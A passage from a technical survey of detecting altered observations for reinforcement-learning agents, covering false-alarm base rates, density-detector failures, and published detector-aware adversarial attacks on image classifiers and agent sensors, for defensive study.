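In the benchmark's altered episodes, about two-thirds of the steps are altered, and the matched comparison uses equal numbers of altered and clean steps. Attacks may be very rare in normal operation. Suppose one step in 1,000 is altered, and a detector catches 99% of altered steps with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 steps, 100 are altered, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean steps, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

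In general, the share of real alarms is

qD / (qD + (1 − q)F),

where q is the share of altered steps, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate. If half of all steps were altered, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. With one altered step in 1,000, F would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real, and to about 0.01% for nine in ten.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this formula to alarms for computer break-ins. He assumed a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. This share would fall only to 58% if the detection rate dropped to 70%, but to about 2% if detection stayed perfect and the false-positive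 rate rose to one in 1,000. Axelsson expected security officers to soon learn to ignore such alarms.

Kernel density's result for the stuck actuator looks much weaker when altered steps are rare. If one step in 1,000 were altered and the threshold were set to catch 95% of those steps, only about one in every 540 alarms would be real.

False alarms also add up over an episode. At a false-positive rate of 1% per step, and with independent steps, 99.3% of clean 500-step episodes (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) would contain at least one false alarm. To keep that share at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

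Far fewer episodes would be disturbed if the false alarms came in bunches. A 1% rate means an average of five false alarms per 500-step episode. If they always came in runs of 50, there would be an average of one run per ten episodes, so at most about 10% of episodes would contain a false alarm.

### A test of transition irreversibility

The follow-up study tested a new score, action-conditioned transition irreversibility (ACTI), with similar controls. ACTI is meant to solve a problem with detectors that predict the next state, which make large errors not only on abnormal transitions but also on normal ones that are hard to predict, such as when a leg hits the ground.

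ACTI adds a second neural network that works backwards, estimating the previous state from the next state and the action. The score starts from the difference between two log-likelihoods,

log q_f(s′|s,a) − log q_r(s|s′,a),

where q_f is the forward model and q_r the backward one. Suppose both log-likelihoods are −8 when a leg touches down normally. They cancel, and the difference is 0. If an abnormal transition has a forward value of −8 and a backward value of −3, the difference is −5. The detector then measures how many standard deviations this difference lies from its clean average at the same time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps.

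The 2026 benchmark compared fifteen detectors in six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained agents per task. The main comparison used the four faults that could be controlled reliably in every task: state noise, dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator. Fault severities were chosen by measuring how much each fault changed the trajectories, before any detector was run, so that the choice could not favour one method.

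ACTI had the highest average AUROC of the fifteen, 0.958, against 0.917 for PEDM, but its backward network brought no measurable benefit. A version with only the forward network, but the same smoothing and time-step correction, had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference well within chance. It also raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier and had slightly better precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of altered steps caught). The authors recommend this simpler version. Their results do not prove that the two versions are equivalent, but they give no reason to train the backward network.

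The improvement came mainly from simpler parts of the method. At the middle severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores raised the AUROC by 0.040 but delayed the alarm by four steps. Correcting for the time step added 0.009 to the AUROC and made the alarm sound 16 steps earlier. This correction may already remove much of the normal difficulty in prediction that the backward network was meant to cancel.

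The choice of comparison also affected the study's results. In an early trial with one agent and no matched times, including the action seemed to raise the AUROC by 0.09, but the full study found a gain of only about 0.01. When the test compared late steps with early ones, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, appeared to detect a fault in clean flights.

For kernel density, the wider test was a setback. Its average AUROC of 0.715 was the second lowest, although it had been third of eight in the original benchmark. The Mahalanobis distance, which it had beaten there, moved well ahead:

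| Task | Numbers per state | Kernel density | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 6 | 0.696 | 0.645 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 0.816 | 0.753 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 17 | 0.769 | 0.890 |
| Ant | 27 | 0.652 | 0.916 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.666 | 0.959 |
| Breakout (a simplified video game) | 128 | 0.693 | 0.797 |

Kernel density did better in the two tasks with fewer than ten numbers per state and worse in the other four. This fits the earlier analysis of how quickly its need for data grows with the number of dimensions. For Humanoid, a single Gaussian needs only 1,080 numbers for its mean and covariance, and 30 episodes of up to 1,000 steps are enough to estimate these reasonably well, but the same episodes cover the 45-dimensional space very thinly. Kernel density got its highest score on LunarLander, the only task in the original benchmark.

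Kernel density's false alarms in this study must also have been concentrated in certain episodes or certain phases of an episode. The detector raised a false alarm on about 4.7% of clean steps. If these alarms had been independent, the first one after a fault began would have come after about 21 steps on average, and real detections should have shortened the delay further, but the actual average delay was 47 steps.

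### Faults that nobody chose

The original benchmark's numbers come from one environment and one trained agent, with 20 episodes per fault. They are presented as a demonstration of the framework, not as a final ranking of detectors. The follow-up covers more tasks and agents, but all of its faults start abruptly at a preset time. Its main averages exclude observation delay, the fault that state-based detectors are least able to detect, because the delay could not be controlled reliably in four of the six tasks.

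Neither study includes a full observation attack. The recording faults falsify observations, but the agent never acted on them. The live faults change the engines or the physics. If the agent had acted on the noisy or delayed observations, it might have flown into rare states, which would have given kernel density more to detect, as the stuck actuator did.

No adversary chose the faults either, so none was designed to be the smallest change that misleads the agent. The benchmark's test of different severities suggests that smaller changes could be much harder to detect. When dynamics scaling made every change in the state 2.2 times as large, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927, but when the factor was 1.15, the AUROC fell to 0.608. The published results do not include the reward the agent lost under each fault, so it is unclear whether the faults that are hard to detect are also less harmful.

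## When low density is a poor sign of alteration

Density detectors are based on the assumption that altered inputs have a lower density than clean ones. Early evidence from attacks on image classifiers supported this. In *PixelDefend* (2017), several attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. A PixelCNN, a neural network that estimates an image's density pixel by pixel, tended to give the altered images much lower densities, although it was given no information about the attacks or the classifier. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed the result for attackers who did not know about the detector.

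A harmful change can leave the density high. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an attack on a model of artificial data (points on spheres) that found misclassified inputs in a region of high density. Images unrelated to the training data can even have higher densities than the training images.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

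Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested neural networks that estimate densities of whole images. Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow. It uses an invertible network f to turn an image x into a row of numbers z with a simple Gaussian density, and computes

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The last term measures how much the network stretches or compresses the space around x.

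One Glow model was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on FashionMNIST, a set of grey images of clothing. Each model then scored unseen images from its own dataset and images from a different one. The scores are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the image's density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher density.

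| Training set | Unseen images from the same set | Images from another set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, each counted as one dimension, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. A low-density alarm would have flagged the CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles before the house numbers. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, two other kinds of density model, also assigned higher density to the house numbers, as did an average of five Glow models. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images.

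Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images, but their pixel values vary less, so they lie closer to the centre of the distribution. For a simplified Glow model, an approximation based on these variances predicts the reversal for any network parameters. To check this explanation, Nalisnick and colleagues moved all pixel values towards mid-grey, and the density of the images rose.

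The same thing happens with a single number. Suppose clean values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the detector's density estimate is exact. The average log density of clean values is −1.419. Altered values with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average −1.044, so the detector scores them as more typical than the clean ones. For an observation made of 3,072 such independent values, the gap of 0.375 grows to 1,152.

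Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that separates the causes. For clean data P, other data Q and a fitted density p, the clean data's advantage in average log density is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL divergence measures how different two distributions are and is zero only when they are the same. H is the entropy, a distribution's average negative log density under itself, and is higher for more varied data. In the example, the first term is 0.318, the second is 0, and the entropy difference is −0.693, for a total of −0.375. The total is negative even though the density model is perfect and the other data are clearly different, because their low entropy outweighs the difference.

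For an agent that acts on camera images, this suggests that the direction of the error depends on the kind of alteration. Added noise tends to lower the density of an image, while dimming, smoothing or blanking the image can raise it.

### The empty centre of a Gaussian

The probability of a sample landing near a point depends on both the density there and the volume around it. In many dimensions, the region of highest density has so little volume that samples hardly ever come from it.

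When 100 independent numbers each have a standard normal distribution, the log density at distance r from the centre is −91.9 − r²/2. The average of r² is 100, and more than 99% of samples lie between distances 8 and 12. The average log density is about −141.9. The log density at the centre is 50 higher, at −91.9, but the probability that a sample lies within distance 1 of the centre is only about 2 in 10⁸⁰, because the volume of a thin shell grows as r⁹⁹ and there is almost no volume near the centre.

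A low-density alarm with a false-positive rate of 5% would flag only points more than 11.2 from the centre. If the 100 numbers were sensor readings, an observation with every sensor exactly at its average would pass, although it would practically never occur in normal operation. The problem is milder for short rows, because the log density at the centre of a row of d numbers is √(d/2) standard deviations above the average, which is 7.1 for 100 numbers but 2.4 for 12.

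The region that contains nearly all samples is called the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose an alarm for inputs outside it. For a batch of M inputs, the alarm sounds if

|(1/M) Σ (−log p(xₘ)) − H| > ε.

They estimate H as the average score of the training data and set ε by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out clean data. In the Gaussian example, H is 141.9 and the centre scores 91.9, so even a batch of one would raise an alarm. Kazari and colleagues' CUSUM detector applies the same principle with its second running total, which catches actions too close to the prediction.

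The typicality test corrected the reversal, but it worked best on groups of inputs. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. With the clothing model, it flagged 14% of batches of two handwritten digits and all batches of ten. An agent receives observations one at a time, so waiting for ten delays the alarm. The test also assumes that inputs are independent, but consecutive observations resemble each other.

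The test also ignores everything about an input except its density. In the Gaussian example, a point with a first coordinate of 10 and 99 zeros lies at distance 10 and has a typical score, even though one sensor is ten standard deviations above its average. Similarly, a PixelCNN trained on images of clothing gave images of letters almost the same densities as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. A Glow model trained on faces also gave CIFAR-10 images densities that overlapped almost completely with those of the faces.

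### The same data in different coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that these problems would remain even if the density estimate were exact. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information in the data but changes the density. In one dimension, the new density is

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) |dx/dy|.

The density rises where the change pushes points together and falls where it spreads them apart.

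Suppose the distance x from a robot to the nearest obstacle, in metres, has the exact density e⁻ˣ. One version of the software stores x, and another stores its natural logarithm, y = ln x. Then dx/dy = x, so the density of y is x·e⁻ˣ. If each version flags the 5% of clean readings with the lowest density, the thresholds are 0.050 for x and 0.041 for y.

| True distance | Density in metres | Density in log metres |
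|---|---|---|
| 0.03 m | 0.970, no alarm | 0.029, alarm |
| 1 m | 0.368, no alarm | 0.368, no alarm |
| 4 m | 0.018, alarm | 0.073, no alarm |

Both detectors use the exact distribution of the same data and have the same false-positive rate, but they flag different readings. The first flags only distances above 3 metres, while the second flags distances above about 4.8 metres or below about 4 centimetres.

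A linear change of units does not have this effect. Switching from metres to centimetres, for example, divides every density by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. Rescaling one variable relative to the others does affect a kernel estimate with a single bandwidth, which is one reason normalisation mattered so much in Villanueva and colleagues' tests. But this is an estimation error that shrinks with more data and a suitable bandwidth.

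Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of observations by density. In the example, storing u = 1 − e⁻ˣ makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so neither density nor a typicality test can tell the readings apart. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the distribution the same.

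Le Lan and Dinh accept that such contrived coordinates are rare, but point out that cameras, image processing and downsampling also transform the data, and nobody designed those steps for anomaly detection.

Another objection is that an impossible input has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would always flag it. The impossible move in Majadas and colleagues' maze is an example. This objection holds for noiseless simulators but is much weaker for real sensors, because even slight Gaussian noise makes every value possible. Le Lan and Dinh assume for this reason that every input has some positive density. Tasks with discrete states, such as a grid, avoid the problem in its original form because relabelling the states doesn't change their probabilities, though the choice of which situations count as the same state still matters.

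### Comparing two densities

A threshold on p(x) treats altered inputs as if they were spread evenly. This assumption depends on the scale used. In the robot example, readings spread evenly over metres are not spread evenly over log metres. A likelihood ratio makes the assumption explicit by dividing p(x) by a second density q(x), which describes the expected anomalies. Changing the scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, |dx/dy|, which cancels in the ratio. If q is uniform from 0 to 10 metres, a distance of 4 metres has a ratio of 0.18 whether the software stores metres or their logarithm. But an operator who chose a q uniform in log metres would get a different ranking.

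Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this method to remove the influence of image backgrounds. With a model trained on clothing images, an image's log density had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, so handwritten digits, which have large black backgrounds, got high densities. Ren and colleagues trained a second model on copies of the clothing images with some pixels replaced at random. This was meant to destroy the shapes but keep the general background statistics. Subtracting the second model's log density from the first raised the AUROC for detecting digits from 0.091 to 0.996. With models trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.931. The improvement was smaller for short DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, from 0.626 to 0.755.

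*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) notes that the method needs both models to capture the background equally well. Ren and colleagues also used other unfamiliar images to choose the settings for the image tests, although they show that simulated anomalies can serve instead. According to *Resultant* (2024), the ratio widens the average gap between clean and abnormal inputs only if the second model gives the abnormal ones a higher average log density than the clean ones, which isn't guaranteed for an unseen attack.

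*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) interprets several other detectors as likelihood ratios too, each with its own stand-in for the unknown distribution of anomalies. For observation attacks, randomly replaced pixels may be a poor stand-in, because an attacker chooses small changes that affect the agent's action.

### From 12 numbers to 28,224

Another problem is that kernel estimates need stored points close to each new one. In Villanueva and colleagues' encoding, an Acrobot transition is 12 numbers: four for each of the two states, three for the action and one for the reward. Agents for Atari games commonly receive four stacked grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers per observation.

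Suppose 100,000 stored points are spread evenly over a cube, and a density estimate needs a smaller cube that contains ten of them. With one variable, the smaller cube covers 0.01% of the range. With the 12 variables of an Acrobot transition, it covers 46% of each variable's range. With the 28,224 variables of the frames, it covers 99.97%, so the ten points can lie almost anywhere. By Chen's formula, halving the error takes 256 times as much data for the Acrobot transition and 2 to the power of 14,114 times as much for the frames.

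Density estimation would be difficult even in 12 unstructured dimensions. Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard (2021), in *Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation*, found that their method struggled above five dimensions with 100,000 samples when all the variables mattered. However, data with many variables often have a simpler structure (*Introduction to Machine Learning*, 2024). In Acrobot, the state and action determine the next state, the action has only three values, and the reward is nearly constant, so only the four numbers of the current state vary freely. This may explain why counting neighbours could work well there.

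Game frames also have a simpler structure, which feature-based detectors such as MDX are meant to use. But the features are a choice of coordinates too, and fitting their distribution better does not necessarily improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) deliberately worsened the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis detector by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, which ignores correlations. The model fit the clean data less well, but detection steadily improved. In the same paper, a diffusion transformer, a much newer image model than Glow, could also fail badly as a detector.

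### Results from tables and newer image models

The reversal seems to be much rarer in data with few variables. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 variables. A plain likelihood threshold had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next best. All methods used settings chosen for the best average AUROC on these same datasets, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

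The definition of a reversal is also narrow, so it can exclude cases where the flow would be useless to an operator. It requires most other detectors to do better than the flow by a clear margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow did worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5, but this did not count as a reversal because most of the other detectors were also below 0.5.

Kim and colleagues attribute the good results to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between variables. Transitions also have fewer dimensions, but their variables are usually more strongly correlated because the next state is close to the current one. The results are encouraging for detectors that work with short transition rows, but they don't show that density estimates behave the same way on those rows as on ordinary tabular data.

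On learned features of CIFAR-10 images, the flow had an AUROC of 0.953, the highest of seven methods, but on learned features of film reviews its AUROC was only 0.501. How well a density over features detects abnormal inputs therefore depends heavily on whether the features separate them from normal ones.

Kim and Yoon correct the reversal in images by adding noise before the flow computes the density. A separate network compares each input's features with those of stored clean images, and less similar inputs receive more noise. Noise raises entropy, which lowers the density of unfamiliar inputs. This restored the expected order in all ten pairs of datasets. A version that gave the flow only the noise performed about as well. Detection in that version must depend on the similarity comparison, because the noise level it sets is the flow's only information about the image.

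Typicality tests have improved with better models. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains for the test on single images, the hardest case. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still treats image likelihoods as unreliable. It maps each input back to the noise from which a flow would generate it, then tests whether that noise fits the expected distribution. Such a test can use more than the distance from the centre. In the 100-dimensional example, it could flag the point with one coordinate of 10 and 99 zeros, because 99 exact zeros don't look like draws from a normal distribution.

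*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises likelihood ratios, typicality tests and similar corrections for reducing a whole model to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods computed at many points inside the model. However, the method examines batches instead of single inputs, so an agent that has to act on every observation would have to wait for a batch to fill.

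## Attackers who know the detector

Even if careless attacks land in low-density regions, an attacker who knows about the detector can look for harmful inputs in regions of higher density. The best-documented example comes from research on image classifiers, where one group proposed a kernel density detector for altered images in 2017 and another group published an attack designed to evade it later that year.

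### A density detector for images

*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a harmful change pushes an image away from the natural images the classifier was trained on. The paper's detector checks for this shift in the features of the last hidden layer.

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that the network reads it as an 8. The detector compares the image's features with those of the stored 8s:

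K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖²/σ²).

The sum covers the training images of the predicted class, φ(x) is the feature vector of image x, and σ is the bandwidth. If the network classifies an image as an 8 but its features lie far from those of other 8s, K(x) is low and the detector flags the image. MDX later applied a similar idea to agents, with one Gaussian per action.

Feinman and colleagues tracked a few images of digits through an attack that takes many small gradient steps. The density under the correct class fell as the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the network's prediction changed. They expected an altered image to move towards the wrong class but stop short of it, and the detector depends on the remaining gap.

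The table gives the share of altered images whose density was lower than that of the original, for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 70.1% |
| Iterative, stopped at the first error | 98.0% | 76.4% |
| Iterative, continued past the first error | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| JSMA (changes selected pixels) | 98.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, few-pixel version | 98.4% | 92.4% |

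The full detector adds a second signal, which is how much the network's answer varies over 50 runs with random units switched off by dropout. The two signals complement each other. When the iterative attack continued past the first error on CIFAR-10, it raised this variation in only 4% of images but lowered the density in nearly all of them.

A small classifier combining both signals had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10. It was trained on examples of the same attacks used in the test, so these figures do not measure how well it detects new attacks. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

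### Adding the density limit to the attack

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors, including this one, against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker does not know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector and all its parameters. The third knows how the detector works but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

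The density detector caught altered MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but failed on CIFAR-10. For 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the closest altered image had a higher density than the original, so a low-density alarm would usually flag the original before the altered image.

This contradicts the 92.4% in the table, but the two groups used different networks and different versions of the attack. The few-pixel version changed CIFAR-10 images by an average Euclidean distance of 2.70. Carlini and Wagner minimised that distance, which averaged about 0.17 on their unprotected CIFAR-10 network. The earlier result may therefore hold only for much larger changes.

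For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner wrote the detector into the attack. Their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), with ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − t, 0).

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. ℓ falls as the network favours the attacker's chosen class more strongly, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack. The new term, ℓ₂, penalises an anomaly score above t and is otherwise zero. The attack first finds an ordinary altered image, which the detector typically catches, and then adjusts it by gradient descent until the detector no longer flags it.

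On MNIST, this attack produced images that the detector accepted, at an average distance of 3.81 from the originals, compared with 2.05 for an unprotected network. Turning 14 or 15 of the 784 pixels from black to white gives a distance of about 3.81, and turning four gives about 2.05. Carlini and Wagner give no success rate for the attack but note that people begin to notice changes of this size.

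The distance of 3.81 probably overstates the protection, because the threshold t was set to the median score of the training images. A detector with that threshold would reject about half of all clean images. Any usable detector has a looser threshold, which an attacker could meet with a smaller change.

The attacker did not need the defender's data either. To save time, the attacker estimated the density from a random sample of 100 training images. In the test with limited knowledge, the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker estimated the density separately from the other 5%. The attack still succeeded with equal distortion.

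A badly designed test can make a defence look stronger than it is, as happened with the dropout detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it failed, with 60% of the altered images still detected, because the attack's objective was poorly scaled and hard to optimise. They replaced it with an objective that favours images to which many randomly thinned networks give the same wrong answer. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, but the changes remained invisible.

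In response, *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) kept the kernel density detector but changed how the classifier is trained. Training rewards the network for spreading probability evenly over all the wrong classes. This gathers the features of normal images into narrow regions, which leaves an attacker less room between the classifier's boundary and the detector's threshold. The paper reports that an attacker with full knowledge then has to add noise that people can easily see.

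Forcing an attacker to add visible noise is a useful defence when a person checks the images. An agent usually acts without such a check, so this defence protects it only if the attack budget limits the attacker to smaller changes.

### Detector-aware tests in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors are much better against attackers who don't know about them, but attacks designed to evade them still defeat many. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an image's features change consistently from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.9999 against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, when the attacks ignored it.

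The attacker then minimised the detector's score while misleading the classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255. At a false-positive rate of 5%, between 77% and 79% of these attacks changed the classifier's answer without being detected. Orthogonal-PGD, a published detector-aware attack, had succeeded in only 66% of cases with the same budget. A detector's result under one such attack is therefore only an upper limit on its robustness.

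The detector made the attacker's task harder. In a sample of 1,000 altered images, the change that best misled the classifier almost always worked against lowering one of the detector's two component scores. The attacker could still usually find a compromise between the two goals.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked each detector through its own score. One was a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between features. Their own detector is a second neural network, the verifier, which checks how strongly it supports the first network's answer. The bypass rate in the table is the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms:

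| Dataset | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis bypass rate | Verifier AUROC | Verifier bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 100% | 0.791 | 57% |
| SVHN | 0.162 | 97% | 0.808 | 57% |
| STL-10 | 0.118 | 99.7% | 0.799 | 51% |

An AUROC of 0.006 means the altered images looked more normal than clean ones in almost every comparison. A typicality test might catch this attack, but the attacker could then aim for an average score.

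The verifier did better because its training included attacks designed to mislead it. In a separate comparison, removing those attacks from training raised its bypass rate on CIFAR-10 from 54% to 99.8%. Its protection also depended on how the attack measured distortion. When the attack limited total Euclidean distance instead of the change per pixel, the bypass rate was 96% on CIFAR-10, 95% on SVHN and 38% on STL-10.

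Keeping part of a detector secret can help as long as the attacker doesn't learn it. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector that relies on a hidden key. Its detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 65% when the attacker knew three-quarters of the key and 55%, close to chance, when the attacker knew all of it. *GeoDetect* (2026) similarly tests nearest-neighbour scores against an attacker who knows the score and the calibration rule but not the clean reference images.

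Examining many inputs together is more promising. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of inputs with a clean reference set, using both the spread of the features and their response to added noise. With batches of ten altered CIFAR-10 images and a false-positive rate of 5%, a detector-aware attack lowered the detection rate from 1.00 to 0.82. With batches of 30, the detection rate under attack was 1.00. When the detector used only the spread of the features, its detection rate for batches of ten fell from 1.00 to 0.19.

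An agent could apply such a test to its recent observations, but the evidence would be weaker if an attacker altered only a few critical steps. In an experiment with an ordinary attack, USAD detected only 35% of the 50-image batches in which 80% of the images were clean. The delay and the similarity of consecutive observations are also problems, as with the typicality test.

### Harm inside the accepted region

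A density threshold divides observations into an accepted region and a rejected one. An attacker who knows the detector can show the agent any observation in the accepted region that the attack budget allows. If any of these observations changes the policy's action, the attacker can cause that change without raising an alarm.

The five stored pole angles from the start, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3 degrees, make this concrete. With h = 1 and the threshold of 2.39, the accepted region extends from about −2.6 to 3 degrees. The agent pushes left when the reading is negative and right when it is positive. Suppose a safety rule also cuts the motor when the reading is more than 4 degrees from upright. The attacker may have three different aims:

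| True angle | Attacker's aim | False reading | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1° | Make the agent push the wrong way | 0.1° | 1.68 | No alarm |
| 1° | Cut the motor for no reason | 4.1° | 3.12 | Alarm |
| 5° | Prevent a necessary cut-off | 2° | 2.22 | No alarm |

In the first case, the detector provides no protection. The true angle would score 1.67, almost the same as the false one, and the attacker needs the same 1.1-degree change with or without the detector.

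In the second case, every reading that would cut the motor lies outside the accepted region, so no attack can trigger a false cut-off without raising an alarm, however well the attacker knows the detector. The same rule fails in the third case because the attacker is hiding an unusual state behind an ordinary reading.

Sometimes a detector only forces the attacker to make a larger change to the observation. Suppose it accepts readings from −3 to −1 and from 1 to 3 degrees, but nothing in between. If the true angle is −2, an attacker without the detector can make the agent push right by reporting an angle just over 0, a change of slightly more than 2 degrees. With the detector, the attacker must report at least 1, a change of 3 degrees. An attacker limited to changes of 2.5 degrees would then fail. The density detector partly succeeded on MNIST in the same way, because the attacker had to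 change an image more to get it accepted.

A transition detector can give more protection because the readings it accepts depend on the previous observation. Suppose that in clean data each push moves the pole 0.2 to 0.6 degrees in the opposite direction, and the detector accepts any move in this range. The true angle starts at −1.0 degrees, the agent pushes left, and the pole moves 0.4 degrees, to −0.6. The attacker can report anything from −0.8 to −0.4 without being detected. All of these readings are negative, so the agent correctly pushes left again.

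This protection lasts only until the next step. The attacker reports an angle of −0.4 degrees and then 0.2, changing the reported angle by 0.6 degrees each time, while the true angle goes to −0.6 and then −0.2. The agent now pushes right although the pole still leans left.

If every real move is 0.4 degrees, the attacker can add another 0.2 degrees of error at each step. The reported pole stays nearly upright while the real one passes the 12-degree limit after about 60 steps, and the detector rejects none of the transitions. If the attack budget limited the total error to 1 degree, the error would stop growing after five steps.

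These examples suggest that a detector works best with a policy that is hard to mislead, since such a policy is less likely to change its action when the detector accepts an altered observation. Results on images support this. When Yun and colleagues combined their detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks, the share of detector-aware attacks that succeeded fell from 77–79% to 6–7%, again with 5% false alarms. For agents, a detector could similarly be combined with the hardened policies of Zhang and colleagues.

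### Would avoiding neural networks help?

Small, carefully designed changes can mislead neural networks, and a detector built from one might share this weakness. Villanueva and colleagues therefore chose estimators without neural networks, inferring that they would be safer.

The first premise is well supported. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, detectors that used an additional neural network were the least effective. One of them caught 98% of altered MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know about it. But when an attack targeted both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

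The second premise, that other estimators lack such a weakness, is only partly true. A kernel density estimate has a gradient, and with a Gaussian kernel it takes a simple form:

gradient of the anomaly score = (x − m(x))/h².

Here m(x) is a weighted average of the stored points, with nearby points counting most. The attacker lowers the score by moving the observation towards this average. In the pole example, the average at a reading of 5 degrees is very close to 3 degrees, so lowering the reading by 0.1 degrees reduces the score by about 0.2. An attacker who knows the stored points can calculate this without a network.

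A neighbour count has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps. An attacker can instead use the distance to the nearest stored transition as a guide, or try many false states and keep those that the detector accepts. In Cart Pole, the attacker can change only the four numbers of the next state, so this search is small.

The formula also shows an advantage of simple estimators. If a reading is far from all stored points, a tiny change lowers its score only slightly, so the attacker has to bring the reading much closer to normal experience. When a detector uses features from a neural network, a small change to an image may move the features a long way. A kernel estimate over short rows of raw numbers avoids that problem.

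But the attacker's target is the policy. Even a detector that measures density perfectly accepts the reading of 0.1 degrees in the first example, because it is a normal reading. The final step of the inference fails because a detector that is hard to mislead can still accept harmful observations.

Simple estimators did not do better overall in the image tests. In Yun and colleagues' comparison, two nearest-neighbour detectors had AUROCs of only 0.52 and 0.53 against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, even though the attack was not designed to evade them. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests, a neural network trained against detector-aware attacks was much harder to bypass than the Mahalanobis detector. These detectors worked on image features, so the results may not apply to transitions of 11 numbers, but they give little reason to think a detector is safer because it has no neural network.

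### A detector based on the policy's loss

Density detectors do not use information about where the policy changes its action. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) presents a method that detects suspicious observations by measuring how the policy's loss curves around the current observation, without estimating how common that observation is.

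The curvature appears in a quadratic approximation. For a small change η to an observation s, the loss J is roughly

J(s + η) ≈ J(s) + gᵀη + ½ηᵀHη,

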